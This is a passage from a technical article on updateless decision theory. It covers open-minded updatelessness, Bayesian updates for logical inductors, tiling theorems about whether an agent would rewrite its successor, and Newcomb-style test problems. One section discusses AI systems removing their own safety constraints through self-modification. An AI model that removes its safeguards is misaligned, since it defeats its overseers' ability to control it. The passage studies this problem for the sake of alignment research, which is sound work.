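`E_p(u | φ) = Σ over o of p(o | φ) × E_p(u | φ, o)`

Each term is the expected utility in one branch, weighted by that branch's probability. Suppose the agent is in the branch with twenty heads, and its choice there makes almost no difference to how likely each branch is or to the expected utility in the others. Then every other term is effectively the same for all its options, so it compares them by their expected utility in its own branch, as an updateful agent would.

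When Omega averages over demonstrations, a choice made after twenty heads changes what the agent earns in all the other branches. A choice can also change how likely a branch is. If a bank scans its customers before lending, someone who wouldn't repay is less likely to get a loan. In cases like these, the agent has a reason to depart from what its current evidence recommends.

Whether the reason is good depends on the prior. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski imagines a prior that gives even odds to two worlds, Earth and a Lizard World whose inhabitants value updateful behavior for its own sake. The lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega. An updateless agent with this prior will refuse Omega on Earth if the reward is worth more than the $45 it gives up, however much evidence it has that it lives on Earth. Even if the prior gives Lizard World only one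 chance in a million, a reward of $45 million is enough to make the agent refuse.

Wei Dai objected that ordinary Bayesians have the same problem. A Bayesian who starts out convinced that a silent god rewards people after death for not eating apples will never eat one, and a sensible prior would fix both cases. Demski replied that an updateful agent has other remedies. Evidence can lower the probability it gives to such a god, and a trainer can correct its estimates of how valuable its actions are. Neither remedy helps an updateless agent, because it relies only on the weight it gave Lizard World at the start. Demski also doubted that a preference for simple hypotheses would rule out such worlds.

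An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, but such a prior is likely to contain some lizard hypotheses. A designer can therefore use the identity to determine when old beliefs should matter, but not to judge whether those beliefs merit that influence.

### What counts as an observation

To use the identity, the agent needs a list of things it might observe. The list is obvious for coin tosses but much less obvious for an agent that is only thinking, because thinking changes its beliefs without any new data. A list of the theorems it has proved so far would leave out most of the change, since it also knows the rough inferences it has drawn from them.

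An earlier approach treated mathematical facts as data. *Universal Inductors* presents logical induction as a sequence of probability distributions over infinite bit strings, in which conditioning on part of a string plays the role of deduction. A sequel, *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, explains why this doesn't give the agent the uncertainty it needs. A powerful inductor of this kind assigns more probability to strings that a short program can generate, such as the digits of π. A string that matches π for a very long time and then differs needs a longer program. So after a long stretch of digits, the inductor is nearly certain of the later ones, even without information that they are digits of π. It is uncertain about which rule produces the string, but Omega's game requires uncertainty about what a known rule will produce.

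Demski and colleagues instead treat the agent's entire belief state as the observation, which for a logical inductor is the day's full list of prices. That leaves the problem of length raised earlier, since the market cannot have priced in advance any statement containing such a list.

### Turning price changes into Bayesian updates

Sam Eisenstat's Bayesian Logical Induction, which he had not published when Demski and colleagues wrote it up, avoids the problem of length. On any day, an inductor's traders buy and sell only a limited number of statements, called "small", and all others are "large". The logical induction criterion does not constrain the prices of large statements, so a designer may set them freely, provided that the number of small statements grows faster than any polynomial. Eisenstat uses this freedom to give the agent coherent beliefs about its own future prices.

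He starts with an inductor Q that already respects the basic laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not". From it he builds a second inductor, P, which must meet four constraints:

1. For small statements, P uses Q's prices, rounded so that each day has only finitely many possible price lists.
2. If P supposes that Q's price list on some later day will be L, it gives every statement the probability that L gives it.
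3. If P supposes price lists for several later days, it follows the latest.
4. P's probability for a statement today equals the average of the prices in tomorrow's possible lists, weighted by how likely P considers each list.

With L[φ] for the price that list L gives to statement φ, the second and fourth constraints are:

`P_n(φ | Q_m = L) = L[φ], for any later day m`

`P_{n−1}(φ) = Σ over L of P_{n−1}(Q_n = L) × L[φ]`

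The rounding must become finer quickly for P to remain a logical inductor. The slow process that publishes theorems must also publish each day's price list, which is too long to make a difference that day but will matter eventually. The agent's beliefs then change from one day to the next exactly as if it had learned the statement "today's price list is L" and updated by Bayes' theorem. This makes an hour of thinking a kind of observation, so a policy can have an entry for it.

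The machine that pays $1 for naming the parity of a digit of π shows what the agent gains. Suppose it now puts the chance that the digit is odd at 50%, and that tomorrow's prices might put it at 10%, 50% or 90%. Let it give probability x to each of the extreme lists and 1 − 2x to the middle one. The average is 50% for any x, as the fourth constraint requires. By the second constraint, the agent expects a price of 90% to be right nine times in ten. The rule "name whichever parity I come to believe in" is therefore worth:

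`2x × $0.90 + (1 − 2x) × $0.50 = $0.50 + $0.80x`

If x is 1/2, the rule is worth 90 cents and a fixed guess is worth 50 cents, so the early agent has reason to rely on the later one.

But the constraints also allow x to be 0, as Demski and colleagues acknowledge. An agent can meet all four constraints by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. The rule is then worth 50 cents, no more than a guess. When the prices do change, the agent has to update on something it gave zero probability, and Bayes' theorem doesn't define such an update. The agent's small beliefs will probably predict that prices move, because traders can profit by betting that they do. The agent's views about its future prices would then differ between the statements it trades and those it doesn't.

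So Eisenstat's construction lets the later agent correct any belief, but only if the early agent gave some weight to the possibility of the correction. Demski and colleagues also propose a version that avoids the awkward approximation of rounding. It replaces the sum with an integral over every possible price list, and uses the probability that tomorrow's true list falls within a small distance of each one, as that distance shrinks to zero. This version still can't make corrections that the early agent gave no weight.

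### Conditions on beliefs about one's own policy

An agent with sensible beliefs about its future prices still has to compare actions. UDT 1.0 does this by supposing statements such as "when my price list is L, I pay Omega". Any statement that contains L is large, but what a young inductor has learned about paying Omega concerns small statements. The inductor needs a way to apply that knowledge to the large ones.

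Demski and colleagues suggest two more conditions. The first, which they credit to Soto, is universal instantiation. To the extent that the agent believes a general claim, it should also believe each particular case, even if stating that case takes an enormous amount of text. For example, if the agent thinks Omega rewards payers whatever they believe at the time, it should also think Omega rewards payers in the belief state described by L. The second condition is that expected values should add as they do in ordinary probability, so the expectation of A + B is the expectation of A plus the expectation of B. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these conditions would be enough to adapt UDT 1.0 to an agent that thinks for longer, but they call the sketch preliminary and have no proof.

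It grew partly out of an earlier attempt, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, a 2023 technical report by Soto, Demski and Alex Appel (listed in *Martín Soto CV*). They added enough conditions to logical induction to state a version of UDT for it. Demski and colleagues later judged that version "not a very good one", and it did not lead to a proof that the agent would keep its own design.

Soto concluded more generally that the framework could represent an agent that learns mathematics as it goes, but left the designer to decide which of the agent's discoveries should influence its actions. Each discovery that does so lets the agent's later self correct a mistake, but also gives other agents a way to steer it. Soto went on to argue that no procedure can avoid this tradeoff.

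### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

All of this assumes that the early agent can describe what it might later believe. Macé and colleagues consider an agent that can't. They distinguish uncertainty about a possibility, which a probability can express, from unawareness, where the possibility has not occurred to the agent. In their game of Chicken, described earlier, Alice has not yet thought of "crazy" predictors, who go straight whatever she does, when she commits to never yielding.

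Then the other driver goes straight, and the idea occurs to her. A closed-minded updateless agent would carry on with its plan. An open-minded one works out what prior it should have started with if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the best policy by that prior, among those consistent with what it has already done.

At the stakes given earlier, Alice should then yield if her revised prior assigns crazy predictors a probability above 1 in 10. At 1 in 20, she keeps going straight. An updateful agent would yield even then, since it can see the other car coming and prefers a loss of 1 to a loss of 10. Alice revises her prior because she has thought of something new, but she doesn't update it on what she has seen. She keeps her commitment unless the new idea would have been a good reason not to make it.

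A normal predictor can exploit this. If it knows that Alice will yield once she thinks of crazy predictors, it has a motive to go straight so that she thinks of them. It would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Compared with closed-mindedness, open-mindedness lowers her payoff by 1 in such a meeting and raises it by 9 when the predictor really is crazy.

Macé and colleagues also define a more guarded agent, which revises its policy only when nobody could exploit the revision. In this game it never yields, and it crashes into every crazy predictor it meets. They show that, in general, an agent can't both follow the best policy by its revised prior and be immune to this kind of exploitation. They prefer following the best policy, and argue that the guarded agent gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. That seems right when the new possibility is common and a crash is costly.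 It is less clear for an agent that expects many clever opponents who can choose which ideas to show it.

To choose a revised prior, an agent could treat all the possibilities it knows of as equally likely, or favor simple ones. Alice might do better to think about what processes produce drivers and how often they produce crazy ones. A popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old possibilities' probabilities fixed. If she had given 60% to cautious drivers and 40% to bold ones, and she decides that crazy ones deserve 20%, the others become 48% and 32%. Macé and colleagues cite philosophers who reject this as a general rule, because a new idea can change how likely the old possibilities are relative to each other. If it occurs to Alice that the road may be a racing circuit, she should also think bold drivers more likely relative to cautious ones.

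An open-minded agent may want to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think this could happen only if open-mindedness takes more computation, the agent fears it will come to hold beliefs it now rejects, or others treat the two kinds of agent differently. The third condition is quite plausible, because others can simulate a fixed policy more easily, which makes it a more effective commitment.

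They don't address uncertainty about mathematics. An agent that works out a digit of π has not thought of a new possibility, because it already knew that the digit could be odd or even. Open-mindedness therefore corrects a prior that leaves out a possibility, but not one that includes every possibility and gives them bad probabilities, unless the agent also realizes that it set those probabilities by a bad method. Clifton later explained, in a comment on Demski's defense of the idea, that it was meant to include this kind of reflection.

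### Uncertainty about which prior is right

In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski treats that second kind of revision as the main one. He asks what prior people should give an AI system, supposing they already know exactly what humans value and how to build an updateless agent. A very broad prior would make the system sacrifice things people care about for the sake of worlds they don't believe in. The natural answer is to give it the prior that humans hold, but nobody can write that prior down.

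Suppose researchers have narrowed the right prior for an AI system to two candidates and can't tell which is correct, though the system eventually will. If the wrong prior is so bad that giving it even half the weight would be catastrophic by the standards of the right one, people would want the system to update fully on which prior is correct while remaining updateless about coin tosses. Demski argues that any agent still working out which prior it endorses is in the same position. *Seeking Collaborators*, his call for people to work on such problems, describes the idea in terms of alignment. Ordinary updatelessness lets an agent act on behalf of a known prior, while open-minded updatelessness lets it act on behalf of one it has yet to discover.

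The later agent can now correct badly chosen weights as well as missing possibilities. Soto objected that this correction is no safer than any other update. Which prior the agent endorses is another fact about the world, and another agent could punish the agent for acting on that fact, just as Omega punishes those who act on the result of the coin flip. He saw no way to tell in advance which updates are safe. He thought researchers would do better to study which kinds of information have been safe to learn in the actual world, and how to get reliable information about what people believe.

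Demski was willing to assume such punishments away to prove clean theorems, as long as the resulting agent also behaved tolerably when the assumption failed. This is reasonable in theoretical work, but when someone builds the agent, the protection holds only if its opponents don't care how it chose its prior.

### Learning to be updateless

A more modest idea, which Demski raised in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, is to give up on an updateless design and train the agent to handle the same problems well. Its designers would specify what it must learn to do in the long run, including when to keep commitments, rather than have it rely on a fixed prior. The agent would then learn its view of what was possible before it knew the facts. Demski hoped that agents that learned this view would be more likely to share it, and so to coordinate, but he wasn't sure.

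His later defense of open-mindedness gives one way to make this precise, a condition called eventual learning. At time t, the agent chooses as an updateless agent would, but with the beliefs it held at an earlier time f(t). Because f(t) grows without limit as t does, the agent eventually accepts every fact, however long the lag.

Suppose time runs in weeks, f(t) is the square root of t, rounded down, and in week t the agent uses its beliefs from week f(t). In week 5 it learns that Omega's coin has landed heads, and Omega asks for $10 that week and every week afterwards because of the same toss. The agent uses beliefs from before the toss through week 24, so it pays $200 in total. In week 25 it begins to use its beliefs from week 5 and stops paying. If Omega tosses a new coin in week 100, the agent uses its beliefs from week 10 and pays again. It therefore keeps the benefit of commitment in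 new games without paying forever for an old one. Lizard World also stops influencing the agent's choices once the delayed beliefs include enough evidence about Earth.

Others can exploit the lag by waiting. If Omega tosses its coin in week 5 and asks for the money only in week 25, the agent refuses, and by its beliefs before the toss that refusal costs it $45. A stubborn opponent in a negotiation can announce a demand and hold out until the agent's delayed beliefs include the announcement. If f grows more slowly, others must wait longer, but the agent also takes longer to correct its first mistakes. Demski uses the condition mainly to show how completely an updateless agent can fail to learn, and doesn't endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

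He also considers keeping the agent updateless but limiting how much it gives up for any one branch, by having the branches bargain. Suppose the agent has $500 and Omega tosses a coin once. If it lands one way, Omega asks for $100 up to five times. If it lands the other way, Omega pays $10,000 for each request the agent would have agreed to. An agent that maximises expected value agrees all five times and has nothing left in the branch where it pays. Nash bargaining instead maximises the product of the agent's final amounts in the two branches. Agreeing once gives $10,500 × $400, or 4.2 million, agreeing twice gives 6.15 million, and agreeing three times gives 6.1 million, so the agent agrees twice.

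Demski points out that the agent in the branch that pays gets nothing in return under this bargain, so it has no reason to agree unless the deal is part of a larger one. The idea does suggest a reason to resist the lizards, since their branch demands a great deal from all the others, but nobody had worked it out when he wrote.

Demski imagines a critic with a more basic objection. An agent that will eventually accept each fact can foresee that it will one day refuse Omega, and by its present beliefs that refusal will cost it money. It therefore has a motive to rewrite itself so that it never learns. Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no proof that a fully updateless agent would not rewrite itself too. He expected that one with a broad and ignorant prior would, because it knew so little.

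## Proving that the early agent would leave the later one alone

The year after Demski's reply, Demski and colleagues offered several such proofs, which they call mathematical sketches. Each assumes certain things about the agent's world and beliefs, then shows that the agent has no reason to rewrite itself. The assumptions deserve as much attention as the conclusions, because some are close to a direct assumption that the agent trusts itself.

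### Trust and tiling

An agent at one decision point trusts the agent at another if it would not prefer to modify that other agent when given the chance. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties always trusts its later versions, so that the properties repeat over time as a tile repeats across a floor. Trust depends on which modifications are available, because an agent may decline every modification on a short list and still want one that the list leaves out.

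If an early agent would rather fix its successor's response than let the successor choose, it expects to lose something by leaving the choice open. The loss equals the most it would pay to fix the response, which is $45 for an updateful agent about to play Omega's game. An early agent that expects to gain by letting its successor choose has no reason to pay anything. Wanting to rewrite the successor is therefore a sign that something is wrong, either with the procedure or with the early agent's beliefs about where the procedure leads.

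An agent can decide badly and still have no wish to rewrite itself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a blackmailer who chooses victims by inspecting agents' original source code. An agent that follows causal decision theory thinks that nothing it does now can affect what the blackmailer concludes from that code, so it sees no point in rewriting itself to refuse blackmail and keeps losing money.

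Tiling is of practical interest because AI systems might remove their own safeguards. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski remarks that if a system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its makers are in effect fighting it and must make sure it never gets the chance. In *Abram Demski*, his MATS research fellowship profile, he argues that observation alone is a weak guide because an intelligent agent can deliberately break an otherwise reliable pattern.

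A proof about an agent that grows must also work without predicting what the later agent will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out this requirement, the Vingean principle, in 2013. The early agent facing the digit machine can't predict whether its successor will answer "odd" or "even", and if it could, it wouldn't need a successor. It has to rely on a more general fact, such as that the successor will calculate before it answers. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, one earlier tool, the reflective oracle, fails this test. It allows an agent to reason about itself by letting any computation look up the output of any other, including its own future output. This makes it easy for an agent to trust its successor, but no real agent can foresee everything its successor will do.

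### Self-modification and its imitation

To isolate the effect of self-modification, Demski and colleagues pair each self-modifying action with an imitation that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. If a robot can rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, it can also make the same movements without changing the circuits.

In Omega's game, suppose the agent can act in two situations. Before the toss it can wait, rewire itself to pay on heads, or pretend to rewire itself. On heads it can pay or refuse. If soldering costs nothing, its six policies have these values under the prior:

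| Before the toss | Planned response to heads | What the agent does on heads | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Pay | Pays | $45 |
| Wait | Refuse | Refuses | $0 |
| Pretend to rewire | Pay | Pays | $45 |
| Pretend to rewire | Refuse | Refuses | $0 |
| Rewire | Pay | Pays | $45 |
| Rewire | Refuse | Pays | $45 |

An agent that rewires itself will pay on heads even if it had planned to refuse. Anyone watching would see the same behavior from an agent that pretended to rewire itself and then paid by choice. Demski and colleagues call this equivalent the effective policy, written eff(π). To find it, one replaces each self-modifying action with its imitation and writes the response it would have forced directly into the policy:

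`eff(rewire, refuse) = (pretend to rewire, pay)`

An updateful agent expects to refuse to pay if the coin lands heads, so it uses the soldering iron to rewire its later self, while an updateless agent expects to pay anyway and gains nothing by soldering.

If an action in the morning rewrites what the agent does in the evening, and the evening action rewrites what it does in the morning, there may be no effective policy. Demski and colleagues therefore exclude decision problems with such loops. They also assume that every self-modification works with certainty.

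### When a single choice settles everything

No agent could be sure to leave itself alone in every possible world, since a world might pay agents to rewrite themselves. A tiling theorem therefore needs an assumption that the world is fair, meaning roughly that an agent's success depends on what it does and not on how it thinks. A fair world may punish agents for walking east, because they could walk another way. It may not punish them for running on C++ code instead of Python. For UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, the assumption is Policy Fairness:

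`if eff(π1) = eff(π2), then E_p(u | π* = π1) = E_p(u | π* = π2)`

Any self-modifying policy has the same outward behavior as its effective policy, so the two are equally good by Policy Fairness. The effective policy contains no self-modification and is among the policies UDT 1.1 compares, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. In the table, "rewire, refuse" ties with "pretend to rewire, pay".

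*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) relies on a similar condition, called modification independence, under which neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs about what it will observe may depend on its self-modifications. The paper mentions that having the utility function punish all self-modification would be an easier way to prevent dangerous changes, but shows that this is unnecessary. The theorem about UDT 1.1 would still hold with such a punishment, because its proof works as long as a self-modifying policy is never worth more than its imitation. The proof can fail only in a world that rewards self-modification.

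Such worlds are easy to imagine. In the game of Chicken, an opponent who can inspect the other driver's circuits might swerve only if that driver has physically lost the ability to turn. Pretending would not convince this opponent, so the driver has a reason to actually give up that ability. This theorem does not cover such opponents, and people disagree about whether a decision theory should have to cope with them.

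Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying even in a fair world. UDT 1.1 makes one choice that settles all its later behavior, so no version of the agent has to trust another. Even if the agent repeats the calculation each time it acts, it does no real reasoning about its other versions. Proving the result for an agent that has to think when it meets a situation requires a different argument.

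### Assuming that the agent coordinates

UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time, while uncertain about its responses elsewhere. That makes it a better model of an agent that has to trust its later self, but it also gives the agent a motive to modify itself. In the button game, an agent that expects its other instance to press red will press red too. If it could instead press green in the first round and at the same time rewire itself to press green in the second, it would do so, because that option is worth $10. Self-modification would give it the coordination that UDT 1.1 has by design.

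The second theorem rules this out with an assumption called Policy Coordination. Write π° for the policy the agent actually follows. Then for any policy π:

`if E_p(u | π* = π) ≥ E_p(u | π* = π°), then for every o, E_p(u | π*(o) = π(o)) ≥ E_p(u | π*(o) = π°(o))`

If another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its responses must also look at least as good when judged separately. The button game violates this condition because pressing green twice is the better policy, yet a single green press looks worse than a single red one.

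If Policy Coordination and Policy Fairness hold, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Suppose it did in some situation o. Policy Fairness implies that the effective version of its policy, which imitates the modification without changing the agent, would be exactly as good overall. Policy Coordination then implies that imitating the modification in o would look at least as good as making it, which contradicts the agent's strict preference for modifying itself.

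Demski and colleagues call the coordination assumption "bold and unjustifiable". The agent in this proof trusts itself because the theorem assumes that it thinks well of its own decisions, and nothing about its decision rule explains why it should. An agent's persistence over time doesn't guarantee coordination either. *agents can get stuck in self distrusting equilibria* treats an agent's successive instances as players in a game and constructs a stable pattern in which they punish one another. The post conjectures that an agent whose actions are fairly consistent over time can be seen as adhering to an identity, through which its instances declare trust in each other.

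### An agent that reasons about its own rule

In the third theorem, the agent gets its trust from knowing how it makes decisions. Let o be the situation it is in now and o′ a situation in which it will act later. For a response a now and a response b later, define:

`V(a, b) = E_p( u | π*(o) = a and π*(o′) = b )`

The proof also uses two descriptions of the later response. J stands for "the later response that belongs to the best pair", and K for "the later response that looks best when judged by itself":

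`J = argmax over b of [ max over a of V(a, b) ]`

`K = argmax over b of E_p( u | π*(o′) = b )`

An agent can be certain that it will do K without knowing what K is, much as someone can be certain that a calculator will display the product of two long numbers without knowing the product. The Vingean principle asks for this kind of knowledge. In what follows, m is a self-modifying action, m̂ is its imitation, and a ranges over actions that do not modify the agent. The theorem has five assumptions:

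1. Limited Self-Modification: m fixes the response in exactly one other situation, o′, and the response it forces there, b_m, does not modify the agent further.
2. Fine-Grained Fairness: modifying oneself is worth the same as pretending to, given that one will make the forced response anyway. In symbols, `E_p(u | π*(o) = m) = V(m̂, b_m)`.
3. Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent expects at least as much from "I will do J" as from the best pair it could name. In symbols, `max over a of E_p(u | π*(o) = a and π*(o′) = J) ≥ max over a and b of V(a, b)`.
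4. Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the two descriptions pick out the same response, so `p(J = K) = 1`.
5. Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will follow the rule of UDT 1.0 later, so `p(π*(o′) = K) = 1`.

The proof starts from the value of modifying oneself and reaches the value of leaving oneself alone without ever going down:

`E_p(u | π*(o) = m)`

`= V(m̂, b_m)` (Fine-Grained Fairness)

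`≤ max over a and b of V(a, b)` (no pair beats the best pair)

`≤ max over a of E_p(u | π*(o) = a and π*(o′) = J)` (Faith in Joint Argmax)

`= max over a of E_p(u | π*(o) = a and π*(o′) = K)` (Action Coordination)

`= max over a of E_p(u | π*(o) = a)` (Knowledge of Decision Procedure)

In Omega's game, let o be the time before the toss and o′ the moment the agent sees heads. Rewiring is worth V(pretend, pay), or $45. Paying is the better response to heads according to the prior, so K is "pay", which also belongs to the best pair. An updateless agent that knows its own rule therefore expects $45 from waiting. An updateful agent also knows its own rule, but that rule will pick "refuse" on heads, while the best pair contains "pay". The step that corresponds to Action Coordination therefore fails, and the agent wants to rewire itself.

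The last two steps replace one description with another because the agent is certain that they agree. This works only for actions that the agent gives some chance of taking. Its certainty doesn't imply that the descriptions would still agree if it took an action it considers impossible. Exploration is meant to solve the same problem in policy selection.

An earlier version of the proof, printed as an appendix, uses a stronger assumption than Action Coordination, namely that learning one response never changes which other response is best. The button game violates this assumption under any prior, because the best press is green if the other press is green and red if the other is red. Action Coordination can hold in that game if the prior favours green enough that a single green press looks best.

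The limit on self-modification is severe, since each action may change only one later response. Demski and colleagues expect that a much looser limit is possible, though some limit will remain for an agent that learns from experience. Such an agent can't learn whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

### Knowing how good the next chess move will be

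Faith in Joint Argmax is the hardest of the five assumptions for an agent with limited computing time to satisfy. In the button game, for example, the agent might not have finished working out what its rule will recommend in the second round, but be 90% sure that the answer is green. Pressing green now is then worth 0.9 × $10 = $9, while pressing green now and rewiring itself to press green again is worth $10. The agent would therefore pay up to $1 to rewire itself, even though it expects to press green anyway.

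Faith in Joint Argmax excludes this agent by requiring it to expect the full $10 from whatever its rule picks. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next move in chess will be before knowing which move it is. Suppose a player's completed analysis will show that the best available move wins with probability 0.7. Halfway through the analysis, the player must already value "the move I will settle on" at 0.7 or more. A player who values it at 0.6 fails the condition and would gladly accept an offer to have the right move forced on them. Demski and colleagues admit that the condition almost violates the Vingean principle. The agent need not know its future actions, but its estimate of their value must be as good as if it did.

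The condition is an inequality, so a player who estimates 0.9 satisfies it. An agent that overestimates its successor will leave it alone, and the theorem applies to that agent as much as to one with accurate estimates. To know that the early agent really gains from the later one, a designer needs separate evidence that the early agent's expectations are sound.

The assumptions also place one expected value inside another, so the agent has to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradiction. Paul Christiano and others proposed a framework for this in 2013, but no computer could run it.

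For an agent that grows more capable, the most important limitation is that K is defined so that the later agent chooses by the same prior p as the early one. Under the theorem, the early agent can be unsure what that prior will recommend, but the later agent does not bring better beliefs to the decision. If it acted on improved estimates, Knowledge of Decision Procedure would not hold for it. The natural fix is to count the later agent's whole state of belief as an observation, as in the earlier sketch for logical inductors, but Demski and colleagues only conjecture that a tiling theorem will follow.

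### Agents that rely on proof

Research on tiling began with agents that rely on proofs instead of estimates. Such an agent acts only when it can prove the action is safe, and it accepts a successor only if it can prove the successor's actions will be safe. Suppose both reason from the same axioms, T. The agent knows that its successor will act only on proofs in T, so to accept the successor, it must conclude that whatever T proves is true.

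Löb's theorem blocks that conclusion. For any statement φ:

`if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ`

The agent can therefore vouch for a proof of φ only if it could already have proved φ itself, which is little use when the successor is supposed to make discoveries. An agent with stronger axioms can vouch for proofs from weaker ones, but then each generation has to reason with weaker axioms than the one before. The LessWrong reference page *Tiling Agents* calls this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff analysed it in the 2013 paper that also introduced the Vingean principle.

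*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the agent cannot affirm the soundness even of its current, unmodified reasoning. One response is to forbid the second agent to act and use it only as an assistant that proves theorems. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may change. Either restriction removes much of the benefit of having a capable successor.

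In May 2025 James Payor worked through a small case, adapted from a puzzle by cousin_it, in which a program has to decide which successors to accept. If it accepts only those it can prove safe, it would reject its own copy, because it fails to prove itself safe. Payor found that a small change to the setup lets the program trust itself again. Such a change is possible because the program can establish, by reading its copy's code, that the copy acts only when it has found a proof, even though it can't establish that what the copy proves is true. A copy can therefore pass a test that requires only that proofs exist. Someone outside the system still has to judge whether the axioms are trustworthy.

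Another way to avoid the problem is to reason with probabilities. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, though he did not prove that any probabilistic agent tiles. Demski wrote under *Seeking Collaborators* that he had lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem. He would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than prove a safety condition for every action. He still expects similar reasoning to matter when agents cooperate, and hopes that Payor's lemma, another of Payor's results, can replace Löb's theorem there.

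### Unreliable changes and agents that learn

Demski published a sequel, "Communication & Trust", in September 2025 as a paper for that year's ILIAD conference. The theorems described so far treat self-modifying actions as a separate class of actions that have known effects and never fail. In the sequel, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. This is closer to the position of a real machine, which can damage itself by crossing a road as well as by modifying its own hardware, and whose repairs may go wrong. Demski considers the paper an incremental improvement.

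The idea came from Scott Garrabrant, who heard Demski speak about the earlier theorems and suggested improving them by letting instances of an updateless agent communicate. In the button game, for example, a reliable note from the first round naming the button to press would remove the 10% doubt that makes rewiring worth $1. Demski recalls in his working notes (abramdemski, 2025) that his first informal sketch of the proof was wrong and that he threw away several drafts.

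A disrupted computation poses a different problem from a successor that reaches better estimates by computing more. An older result by Sam Eisenstat, which *Seeking Collaborators* describes as limited, does concern agents that use logical inductors. It assumes that departing from the usual policy for a fixed number of steps makes no difference, in the limit, to what the agent can expect. This assumption is false in any world where one early mistake can do permanent damage.

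*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* is a more recent attempt to address the chess problem directly. It appeared on the personal website of Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics, so its proofs call for more caution than a reviewed paper's. It lets the agent undervalue its own later choice by an amount ε. This error does not grow in the remaining steps of the third theorem, so the agent prefers a self-modification by at most ε. In the button game with 90% confidence, ε is $1.

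The next step is to show that ε shrinks as the agent learns. The agent considers hypotheses, each with a recommended pair of responses and a predicted payoff, and compares the predictions with the payoffs it receives. Over many rounds, the average shortfall tends to zero. This does not rule out occasional large errors, and a single bad round is enough for the agent to rewrite itself.

Learning of this kind also requires a suitable environment or suitable habits in the agent. Suppose option A earns 0.9 if the later response is X and 0.2 if it is Y, while option B earns 0.8 and 0.1. A is better whichever response follows. But if the agent expects to follow A with Y and B with X, it expects 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B, so it picks B. It would then welcome a modification that forced X after A, because it could then take A and earn 0.9.

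One solution is to assume that the present choice carries no information about the later one. Another is to have the agent try every pair of ordinary responses infinitely often, but with decreasing frequency. It never has to try an irreversible modification, because under Fine-Grained Fairness the modification is worth the same as a pair of ordinary responses that it can test. The second solution does not help an agent that makes the choice only once or that could not survive some of the experiments.

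All of this still assumes that the early and later agents share one logical inductor. If the successor runs its own, there are two sets of prices, and the step that compares keeping the successor with rewriting it no longer works as written. *Tiling Without Omniscience* leaves that case open but suggests using the communication mechanism from Demski's sequel. The early agent would then pass on the structure of the questions that matter to its decisions, along with a commitment to keep estimating them well, rather than try to predict what its successor will do.

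## Testing with predictors: Newcomb's problem, the hitchhiker and Agent Simulates Predictor

The tiling theorems do not yet cover a successor that reasons better than the agent that made it, so a designer also needs tests. A test is a decision problem with known payoffs, so the designer can compare what a procedure earns with what the best policy would have earned. In the oldest of these problems, a predictor forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast.

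### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque, and a predictor has put $1,000,000 in it only if it predicted that the agent would leave box A. The agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969, and it is named after the physicist William Newcomb. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses these payoffs and a predictor that has been right 99% of the time.

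A causal decision theorist argues that box B is already full or empty, and that two-boxing brings $1,000 more either way. An evidential decision theorist treats the choice as evidence about the forecast:

`one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000`

`two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000`

By this calculation, one-boxing is better whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. UDT also one-boxes, because under its prior the box is more likely to be full if its policy is to one-box.

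The problem therefore distinguishes causal from evidential reasoning, but not updateful agents from updateless ones. When the agent chooses, it has seen nothing that depends on the forecast, so updating does no harm and an updateful evidential agent does as well as UDT.

A procedure can also one-box for a bad reason, by treating every correlation as though it were a forecast of its choice. Yudkowsky and Soares test for this with the smoking lesion problem. In this hypothetical world, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them cancer, while only 1% of people without it get cancer. Smoking itself is harmless and worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. A simple evidential agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, so it gives up $1,000 without reducing its risk of cancer.

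They argue that an agent should one-box and smoke. Even a causal agent would accept a binding commitment to one-box if it were offered before the forecast, because the commitment makes a full box more likely. It would turn down a commitment not to smoke, since that has no effect on the lesion. They propose functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses the output of its decision function that would have the best results. The predictor has a model of that function, so its forecast changes with the output, but the lesion contains no such model and is unaffected.

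Defenders of two-boxing reply that Newcomb's problem just rewards irrational people, and that someone could equally well invent a predictor that enriches agents who always pick the alphabetically first option. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such a predictor would reward a way of deciding, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice. This distinction matters when choosing tests for decision theories. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a "mind police" case, in which Omega destroys every agent that it judges to be using a particular decision theory. Any theory fails if Omega targets it, so the failure is not evidence of the theory's quality.

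### Transparent boxes and the hitchhiker

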